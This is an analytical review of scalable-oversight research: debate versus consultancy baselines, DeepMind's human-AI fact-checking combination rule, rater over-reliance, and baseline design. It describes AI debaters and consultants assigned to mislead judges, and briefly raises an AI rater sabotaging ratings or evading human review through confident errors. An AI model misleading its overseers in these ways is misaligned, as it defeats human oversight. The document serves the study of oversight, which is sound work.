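In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges and got a better result. Debaters could read it and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and consultant. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024)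 hid the text in the same way and used AI debaters throughout. They trained 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

| Study | Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
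| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 10-point lead over consultancy in the first row is significant (p = 0.04), but the test treated 250 sessions as independent even though they involved the same 19 people. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments in their final test, but on only 47 questions, so the gap could differ on another set of questions.

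The 28-point gain over no help in the study by Khan and colleagues is hard to interpret because judges without help had no access to the story, while judges of a debate saw verified quotations from it. Much of the gain could come from reading those passages. When the researchers gave AI judges only the quotations, the judges did better than when they also saw the arguments, because the arguments helped the dishonest side more. A fairer test of debate would compare it with showing judges only relevant quotations.

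Kenton and colleagues tested debate with and without a text hidden from the judge. The judges were all AI models, usually weaker than the debaters, and answered questions from nine sets covering reading, science, mathematics, logic and images. They did better with debate than with assigned consultancy throughout. When a text was hidden, all but the weakest judge model also did better with debate than with no help, but judges did best when they could read the text themselves. Without a hidden text, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

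### Is assigned consultancy a fair baseline?

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In a 2024 LessWrong post, Fabien Roger had proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how a developer would probably use an AI, since few would tell it to defend an answer it believes is wrong. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. In ordinary use, the model picks that answer itself, as in open consultancy.

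In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so b was 60%. Overall accuracy was 74%, so a must have been about 88%. If the consultants had argued for the right answer 75% of the time, judges would have scored about 81%. If they had done so 86% of the time, judges would have matched the 84% they achieved with debate. This assumes that a and b would stay the same, but b would probably be lower. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did worse against a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer itself than against one that researchers had told to defend it, probably because models choose wrongly on harder questions.

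In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant's preferred answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in a debate.

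Debate can give lower overall accuracy than consultancy and still help judges catch more of the AI's mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges in consultancy are right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, compared with 85% and 50% in debate. Consultancy gives higher overall accuracy if the AI is right on more than 75% of questions, but judges still catch two and a half times as many of the AI's errors in debate.

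Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to both baselines. They argue that beating assigned consultancy only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy flatters the judge because current models are usually truthful. A judge who believes everything such a model says will score well, although this amounts to no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much a method rewards an AI for telling the truth:

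Agent score difference = log(P₁) − log(P₂)

P₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI argues for it, and P₂ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI argues for that one. If P₁ is 0.8 and P₂ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. In a small test with 100 school maths problems and an AI judge, debate scored highest and consultancy did worse than giving the judge no help.

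This measure is closer to assigned consultancy than Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest. Suppose an AI's reward is the share of judges it convinces, without logarithms. A truthful consultant convinces a share a and a dishonest one convinces 1 − b, so the AI gains a + b − 1 by being honest. When researchers assign sides evenly, that gain equals twice the judge's accuracy, minus 1. The same formula holds for debate, so on this simpler scale, this measure and judge accuracy always rank the methods in the same order. For the human debaters above, honesty raised the share of judges convinced by 68 percentage points in debate and 48 in consultancy.

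That supports the defence Michael and colleagues gave for assigning answers. They intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the AI actively misleads people who cannot tell true answers from false ones. Assigned consultancy is a reasonable baseline for testing which method better protects a judge from a misleading adviser. To test whether debate would make people more accurate with a particular AI, a study needs to compare it with open consultancy and the AI's own score instead.

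### 507 judges and ten topics

The largest set of recent experiments with human judges used assigned consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), accepted at NeurIPS, analyses answers from 507 people in five experiments. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers gave it no text that the judges couldn't see.

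Each person first said which of two general claims was true, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After three rounds of debate or consultancy about the specific statements, they chose again.

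People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy (p = 1.0). Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

The starting accuracy partly reflects the design. The researchers wanted about half the judges to hold the wrong general belief, so they removed participants at random from the larger side where necessary. People with the wrong general belief also tended to choose the wrong specific statement, which is why the debate group started below 50%. Those people gained 24 points from debate, while people with the right belief gained 9. If 80% of judges had held the right belief, the same results would imply a rise from about 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

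People who read debates also scored far below what an AI could score alone. Carro and colleagues did not report Claude Opus 4.5's own accuracy, but five other models, including the older Claude Sonnet 4, chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Someone who deferred to one of them would have done much better than the 57.6% people reached with debate. As with other tests of oversight, this comparison matters less if the AI might be trying to mislead people.

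### A change in one group is not a difference between groups

Carro and colleagues summarise these results as "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not." But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish that debate works better than consultancy. A non-significant result leaves open the possibility of no effect but does not show that there was none. Suppose one group gains 10 points and another gains 8, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first gain is significant, but the 2-point difference between them has a standard error of about 7, so it is not significant.

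Consultancy changed accuracy by −2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to 12. The interval for debate is about 7 to 26, so the two overlap. For human judges, the researchers report a test directly comparing two forms of debate, but none directly comparing debate with consultancy.

Their tables contain enough information to make that comparison. There were 92 judges in the debate group, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after, and 80 in the consultancy group, of whom 41 were right before and 39 after. The tables also show how many people switched in each direction. Three ways of comparing the groups give different answers:

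| Comparison | Debate's lead | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 | 0.25 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | 12.4 points | −2 to 27 | 0.09 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |

These p-values are not corrected for multiple tests. Only the comparison of changes has a p-value below 0.05, and more than half of its 18.8-point difference comes from the debate group being 10 points less accurate before anyone had read an argument. A group that starts below 50% on two-option questions also tends to improve if people who guessed guess again. The debate judges were also more likely to hold the wrong general belief (49%, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges) and were paid more on average (about £17 an hour, compared with £11).

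In two other experiments in the same paper, people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose by 11 points among 127 people in one and by 4 points among 105 people in the other, so the headline gain of 16 points is the largest of three estimates of much the same thing. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This is strong evidence that people did better after reading a debate, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the arguments, because there was no group that answered twice without reading a debate.

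Pooling the three groups also makes the comparison with consultancy depend less on whether it uses final accuracy or change. Debate leads by 10 points on final accuracy (p = 0.11) and by 13 points on change (p = 0.10). Debate may well be better, but 80 consultancy judges are too few to show it. A study would need about 390 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in final accuracy.

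The same problem affects an argument about more capable AI in the paper by Michael and colleagues. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with skilled human debaters and lost by 2 points with GPT-4. Michael and colleagues took this as evidence that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled. The difference between these results is 12 points, with a standard error of about 8 (p = 0.15). Khan and colleagues provide better support for the claim. AI judges became more accurate when they made the AI debaters more persuasive, and less accurate when they made the consultants more persuasive.

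*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference between groups directly. People's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The 10-point difference in final accuracy was significant (p < 0.01), and the groups had started less than 2 points apart. This is stronger evidence that debate beats assigned consultancy for human judges, though it does not show how debate compares with an AI that picks its own side.

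### Votes among judges who never met

Carro and colleagues report their highest accuracy for voting. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028) and larger than the gain for individual judges.

After collecting the data, the researchers combined people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. These people came from the three experiments described above, so the voting results are not a new test of debate.

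Voting also exaggerates the gain. If three people are each right with probability p and make errors independently, their majority is right with this probability:

Majority's accuracy = 3p² − 2p³

The formula predicts that a majority vote will be less accurate than individuals when their accuracy is below 50%, and more accurate when it is above 50%. For the pooled individual scores, it converts 48.5% to 47.7% and 58.6% to 62.8%. A 10-point gain for individuals therefore becomes a 15-point gain for groups, partly because voting lowers the starting score. The actual groups started even lower than the formula predicts, probably because people with the same wrong general belief often made the same mistake.

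The relevant comparison for choosing between one judge and three is their accuracy after the debate. Individual judges averaged 58.6%. A simple vote among three judges scored about 4 points higher, and a vote weighted by confidence scored about 7 points higher. With 72 groups, the standard error of each vote's accuracy is nearly 6 points, so either advantage could be due to chance. The weighted vote was correct in only two more groups than the simple vote.

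Discussion did not improve accuracy either. In the experiment with 127 people, accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after small-group discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Pooled votes therefore look at least as good as discussion here, and they cost less. The researchers did not calculate pooled votes for the consultancy judges, so the results cannot show whether groups benefit more from debate than from consultancy.

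### When no AI has to argue for an answer it rejects

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy, the baseline missing from the human experiments above. The judges were AI models, so the results don't show how people would do. A proposer, which was a stronger model than the judge, wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued that it was right. The judge could see the whole problem and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. In debate, it also heard from a critic, which agreed or disagreed with the proposer according to its own assessment.

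They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. This prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting every solution from a good model. If 62.5% of a proposer's solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 62.5% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38 out of 1.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested, depending on the pair and the prompt. The other two pairs showed no significant change (+1.4 and −0.2 points). Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single independent critique could therefore replace a full debate and use fewer resources.

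Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once a critic was involved. The researchers call this a hypothesis, since five pairs are too few to establish it.

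Their explanation also suggests another baseline, the critic's verdict alone. If the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, using its verdict would already improve on a judge who sees only the solution. Debate would have to beat this baseline to show that the judge adds something.

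## Raters checking facts with Google DeepMind's assistant

Studies of debate rarely show whether the human judge adds anything to what an AI could decide alone. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for fact-checking in a study published in October 2025 and later revised. They scored single raters, majority votes, an AI rater and a fixed combination rule on the same set of sentences. They then applied the rule with raters who had AI help.

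### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

The set contained 1,918 sentences that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an example from the paper, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater has to decide whether certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

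The raters were crowd workers from Prolific. They took a short tutorial and could search the web, so even the unassisted raters did not have to rely on memory alone.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers discarded attempts in the wrong format, which left about 33, and took the most common verdict as the AI's answer. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that answer.

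The combination rule used this score to decide who had the last word:

Final answer = the AI's verdict if its confidence is above 0.62, and otherwise the majority vote of the human raters

The AI's verdict stood if at least 21 of its 33 attempts agreed, a confidence of 0.64 or higher. People decided the other 280 sentences, 15% of the total, where confidence was 0.61 or lower.

Single unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and the AI alone 87.7%. The rule scored 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% when the raters could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict.

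### One result against four baselines

The final 91.3% looks very different depending on which of the other four scores it follows.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Gain in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unassisted rater | 75.1% | 16.2 | 65% |
| Majority vote of unassisted raters | 80.6% | 10.7 | 55% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 3.6 | 29% |
| The rule with unassisted raters | 89.3% | 2.0 | 19% |

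Only the 2.0 points could measure the value of the assistance, because that comparison uses the same AI, rule and sentences on both sides. Of the other 14.2 points, 5.5 come from pooling the raters' answers, 7.1 from then handing the whole job to the AI, and 1.6 from giving the doubtful sentences back to people. The assistance therefore accounts for about an eighth of the gain over a single rater. If DeepMind had led with a comparison to people working alone, as OpenAI did when it announced CriticGPT, it could have reported 65% fewer errors.

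The second row is less certain than the others because an appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority vote. If that figure is right, the gain over the vote is 6.6 points and the reduction in errors is 43%.

The 3.6 points are the relevant figure for deciding whether to involve people at all. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) reports that the modest lead over AI-only systems in Jain's DeepMind work discouraged some of the team. Jain disagreed, left the company in May 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to build hybrid human-AI judges.

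Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved that a score on known answers doesn't reflect. An AI rater might have weaknesses that another AI can exploit, or might one day sabotage the ratings, and people may be harder to fool in the same way. This is a fair argument against using the AI's solo performance as the only baseline, but the study didn't test it, because nobody tried to deceive the raters or the AI.

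### How 13 points become two

On the 280 sentences that went to people, the assistance appears to have made a large difference:

| Who decides | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 111 |
| Majority vote, unassisted | 71.3% | 80 |
| Majority vote, with search results and evidence | 84.5% | 43 |

The assisted vote beats the unassisted one by 13.2 points and makes almost half as many errors. But on the other 1,638 sentences the AI's verdict stands whatever people think, so the gain there is zero:

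Overall gain = share of items sent to people × gain on those items

Here that is 14.6% × 13.2, or 1.9 points, which matches the published 2.0 apart from rounding. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know whether a study is reporting how well people did on the cases they saw (13.2) or how much the whole system improved (2.0).

The AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Even perfect raters would not have corrected those, so no assistance could have raised the rule's score above about 93.5%. This limit matters more for oversight than the 2.0 points, because the AI's own confidence determines which sentences people check, and more than half of its mistakes never reached a person.

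Raising the threshold would send more of those errors to people, but it would also send them many sentences that the AI rated correctly and they did not. Jain and colleagues found that when people rated every sentence, those with AI help did better than those without it, but not better than the AI alone. An ordinary experiment that gave people help on every sentence would therefore have found augmentation but no complementarity. Reaching 91.3% required both the rule for sending sentences to people and the AI help.

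### Nine kinds of help

To find out which help worked best, the researchers divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Of those nine, one saw only the search results, and another saw the search results plus the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence. Six more differed in whether they saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group read two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, which is close to a one-round debate.

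Only the search results with evidence significantly improved individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences. Splitting the scores by whether the AI was right shows why fuller help improved accuracy less.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

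The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points where it was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. Because the AI was right on only about six in ten sentences, this over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less where the AI was right but lost nothing where it was wrong.

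Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations can still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees the quotations without a verdict also has to read them to reach an answer. Raters took longer with all nine kinds of help, so some of the gain could come from the extra time. The study had no unassisted group that spent as long. But the raters who saw only search results took the longest and did no better than those without help, so time alone is a poor explanation for the gain.

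The ranking also depends on how often the AI is right about the sentences people see. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same on a set where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, as it was overall, the full write-up would raise accuracy by about 11 points and the evidence alone by about 7. The evidence alone would be better only if the AI were right on less than about 74% of the sentences. A study that tested both on an ordinary mix of easy and hard sentences could therefore choose the full write-up and report a larger gain for it, even though it causes more over-reliance.

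Raters who saw arguments for both sides did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help. They seem to have ignored much of what they read. The researchers point out that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that this group had twice as much text to read as any other.

The evidence for a single best form of help is weaker than it looks in the table. Showing search results and evidence was better than no help (p = 0.023), but this was one of nine such comparisons and would not be significant after a standard correction for nine tests. This form of help was significantly better than the debate and than a verdict with a confidence score, but not than the other six. The finding that raters over-relied on a verdict with a confidence score but not on a verdict alone is also weakly supported. Over-reliance on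 the verdict with a confidence score was just significant (p = 0.042), and the largest non-significant effect was almost the same size. There is much stronger evidence that showing a full argument for a verdict misled raters (p < 0.001).

Paying people for accuracy did not fix this. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. When the AI was wrong, they still did significantly worse with the full write-up. With the bonus, the evidence raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, which was not significant (p = 0.35).

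### When the raters had practised

The researchers later returned to the same pool of crowd workers, many of whom had by then done similar tasks. Across the whole set, single unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the wave that compared the nine kinds of help. This 6.8-point rise without AI is slightly larger than the 6.0 points that evidence had added for less practised raters.

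Help now made little difference or did harm:

| Rule with practised raters' majority vote | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Full write-up with verdict | 89.3% |
| Full write-up with verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

All four still beat the AI's 87.7%, so there was still complementarity. But the gain from evidence shrank to 0.2 points, and single raters who saw all the assistance, including the confidence score, did significantly worse on the doubtful sentences than those who saw none (70.0% against 74.1%, p = 0.004). Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target" and argue that developers will have to keep adapting the assistance as raters improve.

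This also casts doubt on how much of the 2.0-point difference the evidence caused. The unassisted votes in that comparison came from the first wave, while the assisted votes came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers acknowledge that practice may help explain why the assisted raters did so well. The difference is too large to be luck, because a gap of 37 sentences would be more than three standard errors from zero even if the two votes had never been wrong on the same sentence.

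Two other comparisons in the paper avoid the problem because the assisted and unassisted raters worked in the same wave. Among the less practised raters, evidence added 6.0 points for single raters on the doubtful sentences, or 0.9 points across the whole set. Among the practised raters, it added 0.2 points to the rule with a majority vote. The assistance therefore probably adds less than one point overall, which is under half of the published difference.

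Majority voting added 9.4 points of accuracy, more than the 6.0 that evidence had added. In the round that produced the 91.3%, single raters with evidence were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Part of the radiologists' gain in the second swarm study likewise came from pooling several people's answers rather than from the software.

Most experiments on human-AI teams would have stopped after the first session. In the wave that compared kinds of help, DeepMind's raters judged only about 36 sentences each. A test that short measures the AI's effect on beginners. If a company employs the same raters for months, its baseline is a practised rater without AI, because unassisted raters will improve too. Against that baseline, the gain from the tool could be much smaller than in the study, or negative.

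Berger and colleagues had argued that experience might help teams by teaching people when to trust the AI. In DeepMind's data, people seem to have become better at the task itself, so the AI's help improved their results less. This does not contradict the earlier argument, because the DeepMind experiments were not designed to teach raters when the assistant was wrong.

The improvement may have causes other than practice. The researchers compared waves of people from one pool rather than following a fixed group, so better raters may have been more likely to return. Some of the later unassisted raters had also used the assistant before and might have learned from it how to search. If so, the assistant had a lasting benefit that raised the unassisted scores and made assistance look less useful. A cleaner test would randomly assign new raters to practise with or without the AI and then score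 everyone without it.

### The threshold, the crowd workers and the labels

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, and they list this as a key limitation. A threshold chosen this way tends to do slightly worse on new data. The bias is probably small here, because accuracy hardly changed near the chosen value. With practised raters, raising the threshold to 0.70 increased the rule's accuracy from 90.3% to 90.4% without help and from 90.5% to 90.7% with evidence.

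They also chose evidence as the best form of help based on its performance on these 280 sentences. They then collected fresh ratings for the final result, which guards against having picked a group of raters who happened to be good. But they reused the same sentences, which may happen to suit that form of help.

The choice of raters is a larger concern. A company would probably not rely on newly recruited crowd workers to catch a frontier model's errors, and the people who supplied the correct labels were specialists. Jain and colleagues accept that assistance which helps one kind of rater may not help another, and their results with practised raters support this. One of the specialists working alone would have been an informative fifth baseline. If that person matched the whole system's 91.3%, better training might achieve as much as the system does. Or specialists might improve the system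 itself, because its rule gives sentences to whoever is better at them.

The scoring also put people at a small disadvantage. Raters could answer that a sentence contained nothing to check, and the researchers counted this as wrong because every sentence in the set contained a factual claim. The AI never gave that answer. Some of the gap between people and the AI, and some of the improvement with practice, could reflect familiarity with the rules of the task.

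As for the labels, the researchers reviewed some of them by hand and found them very accurate. That is reassuring, but too vague to show whether they can settle a difference of 38 sentences in 1,918. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and those mistakes are unrelated to the raters' own, then:

Measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

If a random 5% of the labels were wrong, the measured gain of 2.0 points would mean a true gain of 2.2. Random label mistakes therefore make the gain look slightly smaller and cannot produce a gain where there is none. They affect the relative gain far more, since the true error rate would fall from 6.3% to 4.1%, a reduction of 35% instead of the measured 19%. Mistakes shared by the raters, the assistant and the specialists would be worse. The assistant and the human raters all relied on the web, and if the specialists did too, a falsehood repeated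 on many websites could mislead them all and be marked correct. The labels are also most likely to be disputed on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure.

### The same rule on other tasks

Jain later led a test of whether the approach works beyond fact-checking. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, long texts, factual claims and detecting deception. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people from Prolific took part. This time the researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and reported results on the rest, leaving out one source on which the AI was almost always right.

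On the 952 remaining test questions, a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the best of three combination rules 69.3%. That rule beat the AI by 0.4 points, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the study can't show whether the gain was real.

On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and people were right, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have done better, scoring about 78%. The rules found almost none of these questions because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the tests of deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

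People in this test were also less accurate than the AI on the questions where it was least confident. They were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, whereas in DeepMind's study people beat the AI by 11 points on the sentences that went to them. Passing this test's least confident questions to people without help would therefore usually lower accuracy. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their score to 38.3%. That is 9.9 points above people alone and 0.6 above the AI, a lead of less than one question out of the 122 in that part of the test.

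Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues note that their participants were not experts, which matters most for the graduate-level science questions. Specialists might have corrected more of the AI's doubtful answers, but they could not have corrected its confident mistakes because, under the rule, they would never have seen those answers.

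## What stronger baselines look like for AI-assisted oversight

Jain's team and Xu's team scored several alternatives on the same items, so they could separate what people, the AI and the assistance each contributed. Few studies need every alternative, and which ones a study needs depends on the decision its results will inform.

| Decision | Main comparison | Most useful extra comparison |
|---|---|---|
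| Give human reviewers AI help | Reviewers with the AI against reviewers without it | More unaided reviewers for the same money |
| Add people to a review that AI already does | People and AI together against the AI alone | A fixed rule that sends some cases to people |
| Replace people with AI, or AI with people | AI alone against the human review in use now | People and AI together |

A gain over unaided reviewers is a reason to give reviewers an AI assistant, but hiring people to check an AI reviewer is justified only if the team outperforms the AI alone or there is evidence that people catch errors the AI would let through.

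An organisation adding people to an AI review may also care more about reaching a set standard with little human review than about the size of a gain. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this case. Researchers use one set of cases to find the rule for passing work to people that reaches a target accuracy with the least human review, then freeze the rule and test it on new cases. The team, mostly at the data company Scale AI, tried this on audits of patient records. Two AI agents were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time alone, but to reach 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. The first agent therefore needed about a third more human review, a difference that researchers could not have predicted from the agents' solo accuracy.

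### People working without the AI

Unaided reviewers should get the same time, pay and search tools as assisted ones. Otherwise, an effect attributed to the AI may come from longer visits, as in the Nairobi clinics, or from 20 minutes with a search engine, as in Recchia's second experiment.

Requiring both groups to spend equal time can also hide an AI assistant's main benefit if it lets reviewers finish in half the time. Researchers can instead let both groups work at their own pace and record how long they take. If the assisted group is slower, researchers can add an unaided group that must spend as long, to measure how much of the gain came from the extra time.

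Researchers also need to check that the unaided group isn't using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on people using AI, lists unauthorised AI use in the control group among the main threats to such trials. If 30% of the unaided group secretly use a similar AI and benefit as much as the assisted group, a true gain of 10 points will look like 7.

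A baseline that pools human judgments should cost as much as the assisted review. Suppose an unaided review costs $5 and an assisted one costs $8 because reviewers spend time reading the AI's output (invented figures). The money for 100 assisted reviews would buy 160 unaided ones, so a fair baseline would have a second unaided reviewer on 60 of every 100 cases, plus a rule for settling disagreements. If researchers pool the assisted reviewers' answers, they should pool the same number of unaided answers.

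### The AI working without people

Researchers should put as much effort into getting good answers from the AI alone as they put into building the assistant, and they should choose the prompt using questions separate from those in the test. In Bowman's experiment, the best prompting method scored about 8 points higher than simply asking the model, which is enough to change whether a study finds complementarity.

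The always-defer baseline needs its own score, which researchers can calculate from the advice in saved conversations. The AI's solo score is not always a substitute. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. On two of the eight sets of items, the AI could search the web when the researchers scored it alone but not when it was helping people, so a person who copied its advice on those sets might not have matched its solo score.

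The main requirement for a fixed combination rule is that it be chosen and scored on different data. Shi and colleagues set their thresholds on part of the data in six sets and used the other two sets only for testing. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked whichever rule did best on the test items, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of people and AI. A fixed rule can therefore be easier to beat than the AI alone, so studies should report both baselines.

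### Sham assistance

People who think they have AI help may try harder or feel more confident whatever the AI does. Researchers can measure this by giving people a fake assistant. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to suit them, when there was no AI. In two online experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, people expected to do better with the supposed AI. In the second, they also rated their performance higher afterwards. Their error rates did not change significantly in either experiment.

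Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found a small effect on performance. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. When people believed an AI was setting the pace, they were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.4% when they believed it was off, and they responded 7 milliseconds faster. Practice mattered at least as much. Between the first and second halves of the session, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.1% and responses became 23 milliseconds faster. About half of the participants had read that the AI made people perform worse, but this made no clear difference to how much they expected it to help.

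In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a test of computer input devices, people again expected more from supposed AI support but performed no better. Sham AI therefore seems to change scored performance by less than a point, if at all, although these tasks were short and simple, and effort could matter more in long reviews. A sham group is a low priority for a study that scores answers against a key and expects a gain of several points. It matters much more when people rate their own productivity or the quality of their own work. Asking everyone beforehand how well they expect to do is a simpler alternative.

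Kosch and colleagues distinguish two uses of a sham system. Comparing a sham with no system measures the effect of expectations, while comparing a working system with a sham removes that effect from the result. Only 4 of the 27 relevant publications they found made the second comparison. For oversight, the sham also has to be harmless. A fake code critic that flags random lines would waste reviewers' time and make the real critic look better than it is. A safer design gives two groups the same search results and tells only one group that an AI chose them.

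### What an ideal decision-maker would score

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a more realistic upper limit than oracle selection. Their rational benchmark is the score a rational decision-maker would get by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, using only what is known at the time. Their rational baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall.

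In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI is confident on 60 of them and right on 48 of those. It is unsure on the other 40 and right on 12 of them.

| How someone chooses between the two answers | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (rational baseline) | 60 |
| Follow the AI only when it is confident (rational benchmark) | 76 |
| Oracle selection | 100 |

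Now suppose that a real reviewer follows the AI on 80 of these questions and gets 58 right, 18 fewer than the benchmark. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 80 times would do so on all 60 confident answers and 20 of the others, and would get 68 right. The reviewer therefore loses 8 answers by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 10 come from following it on the wrong questions, or discrimination loss. (They divide both by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 16 here.)

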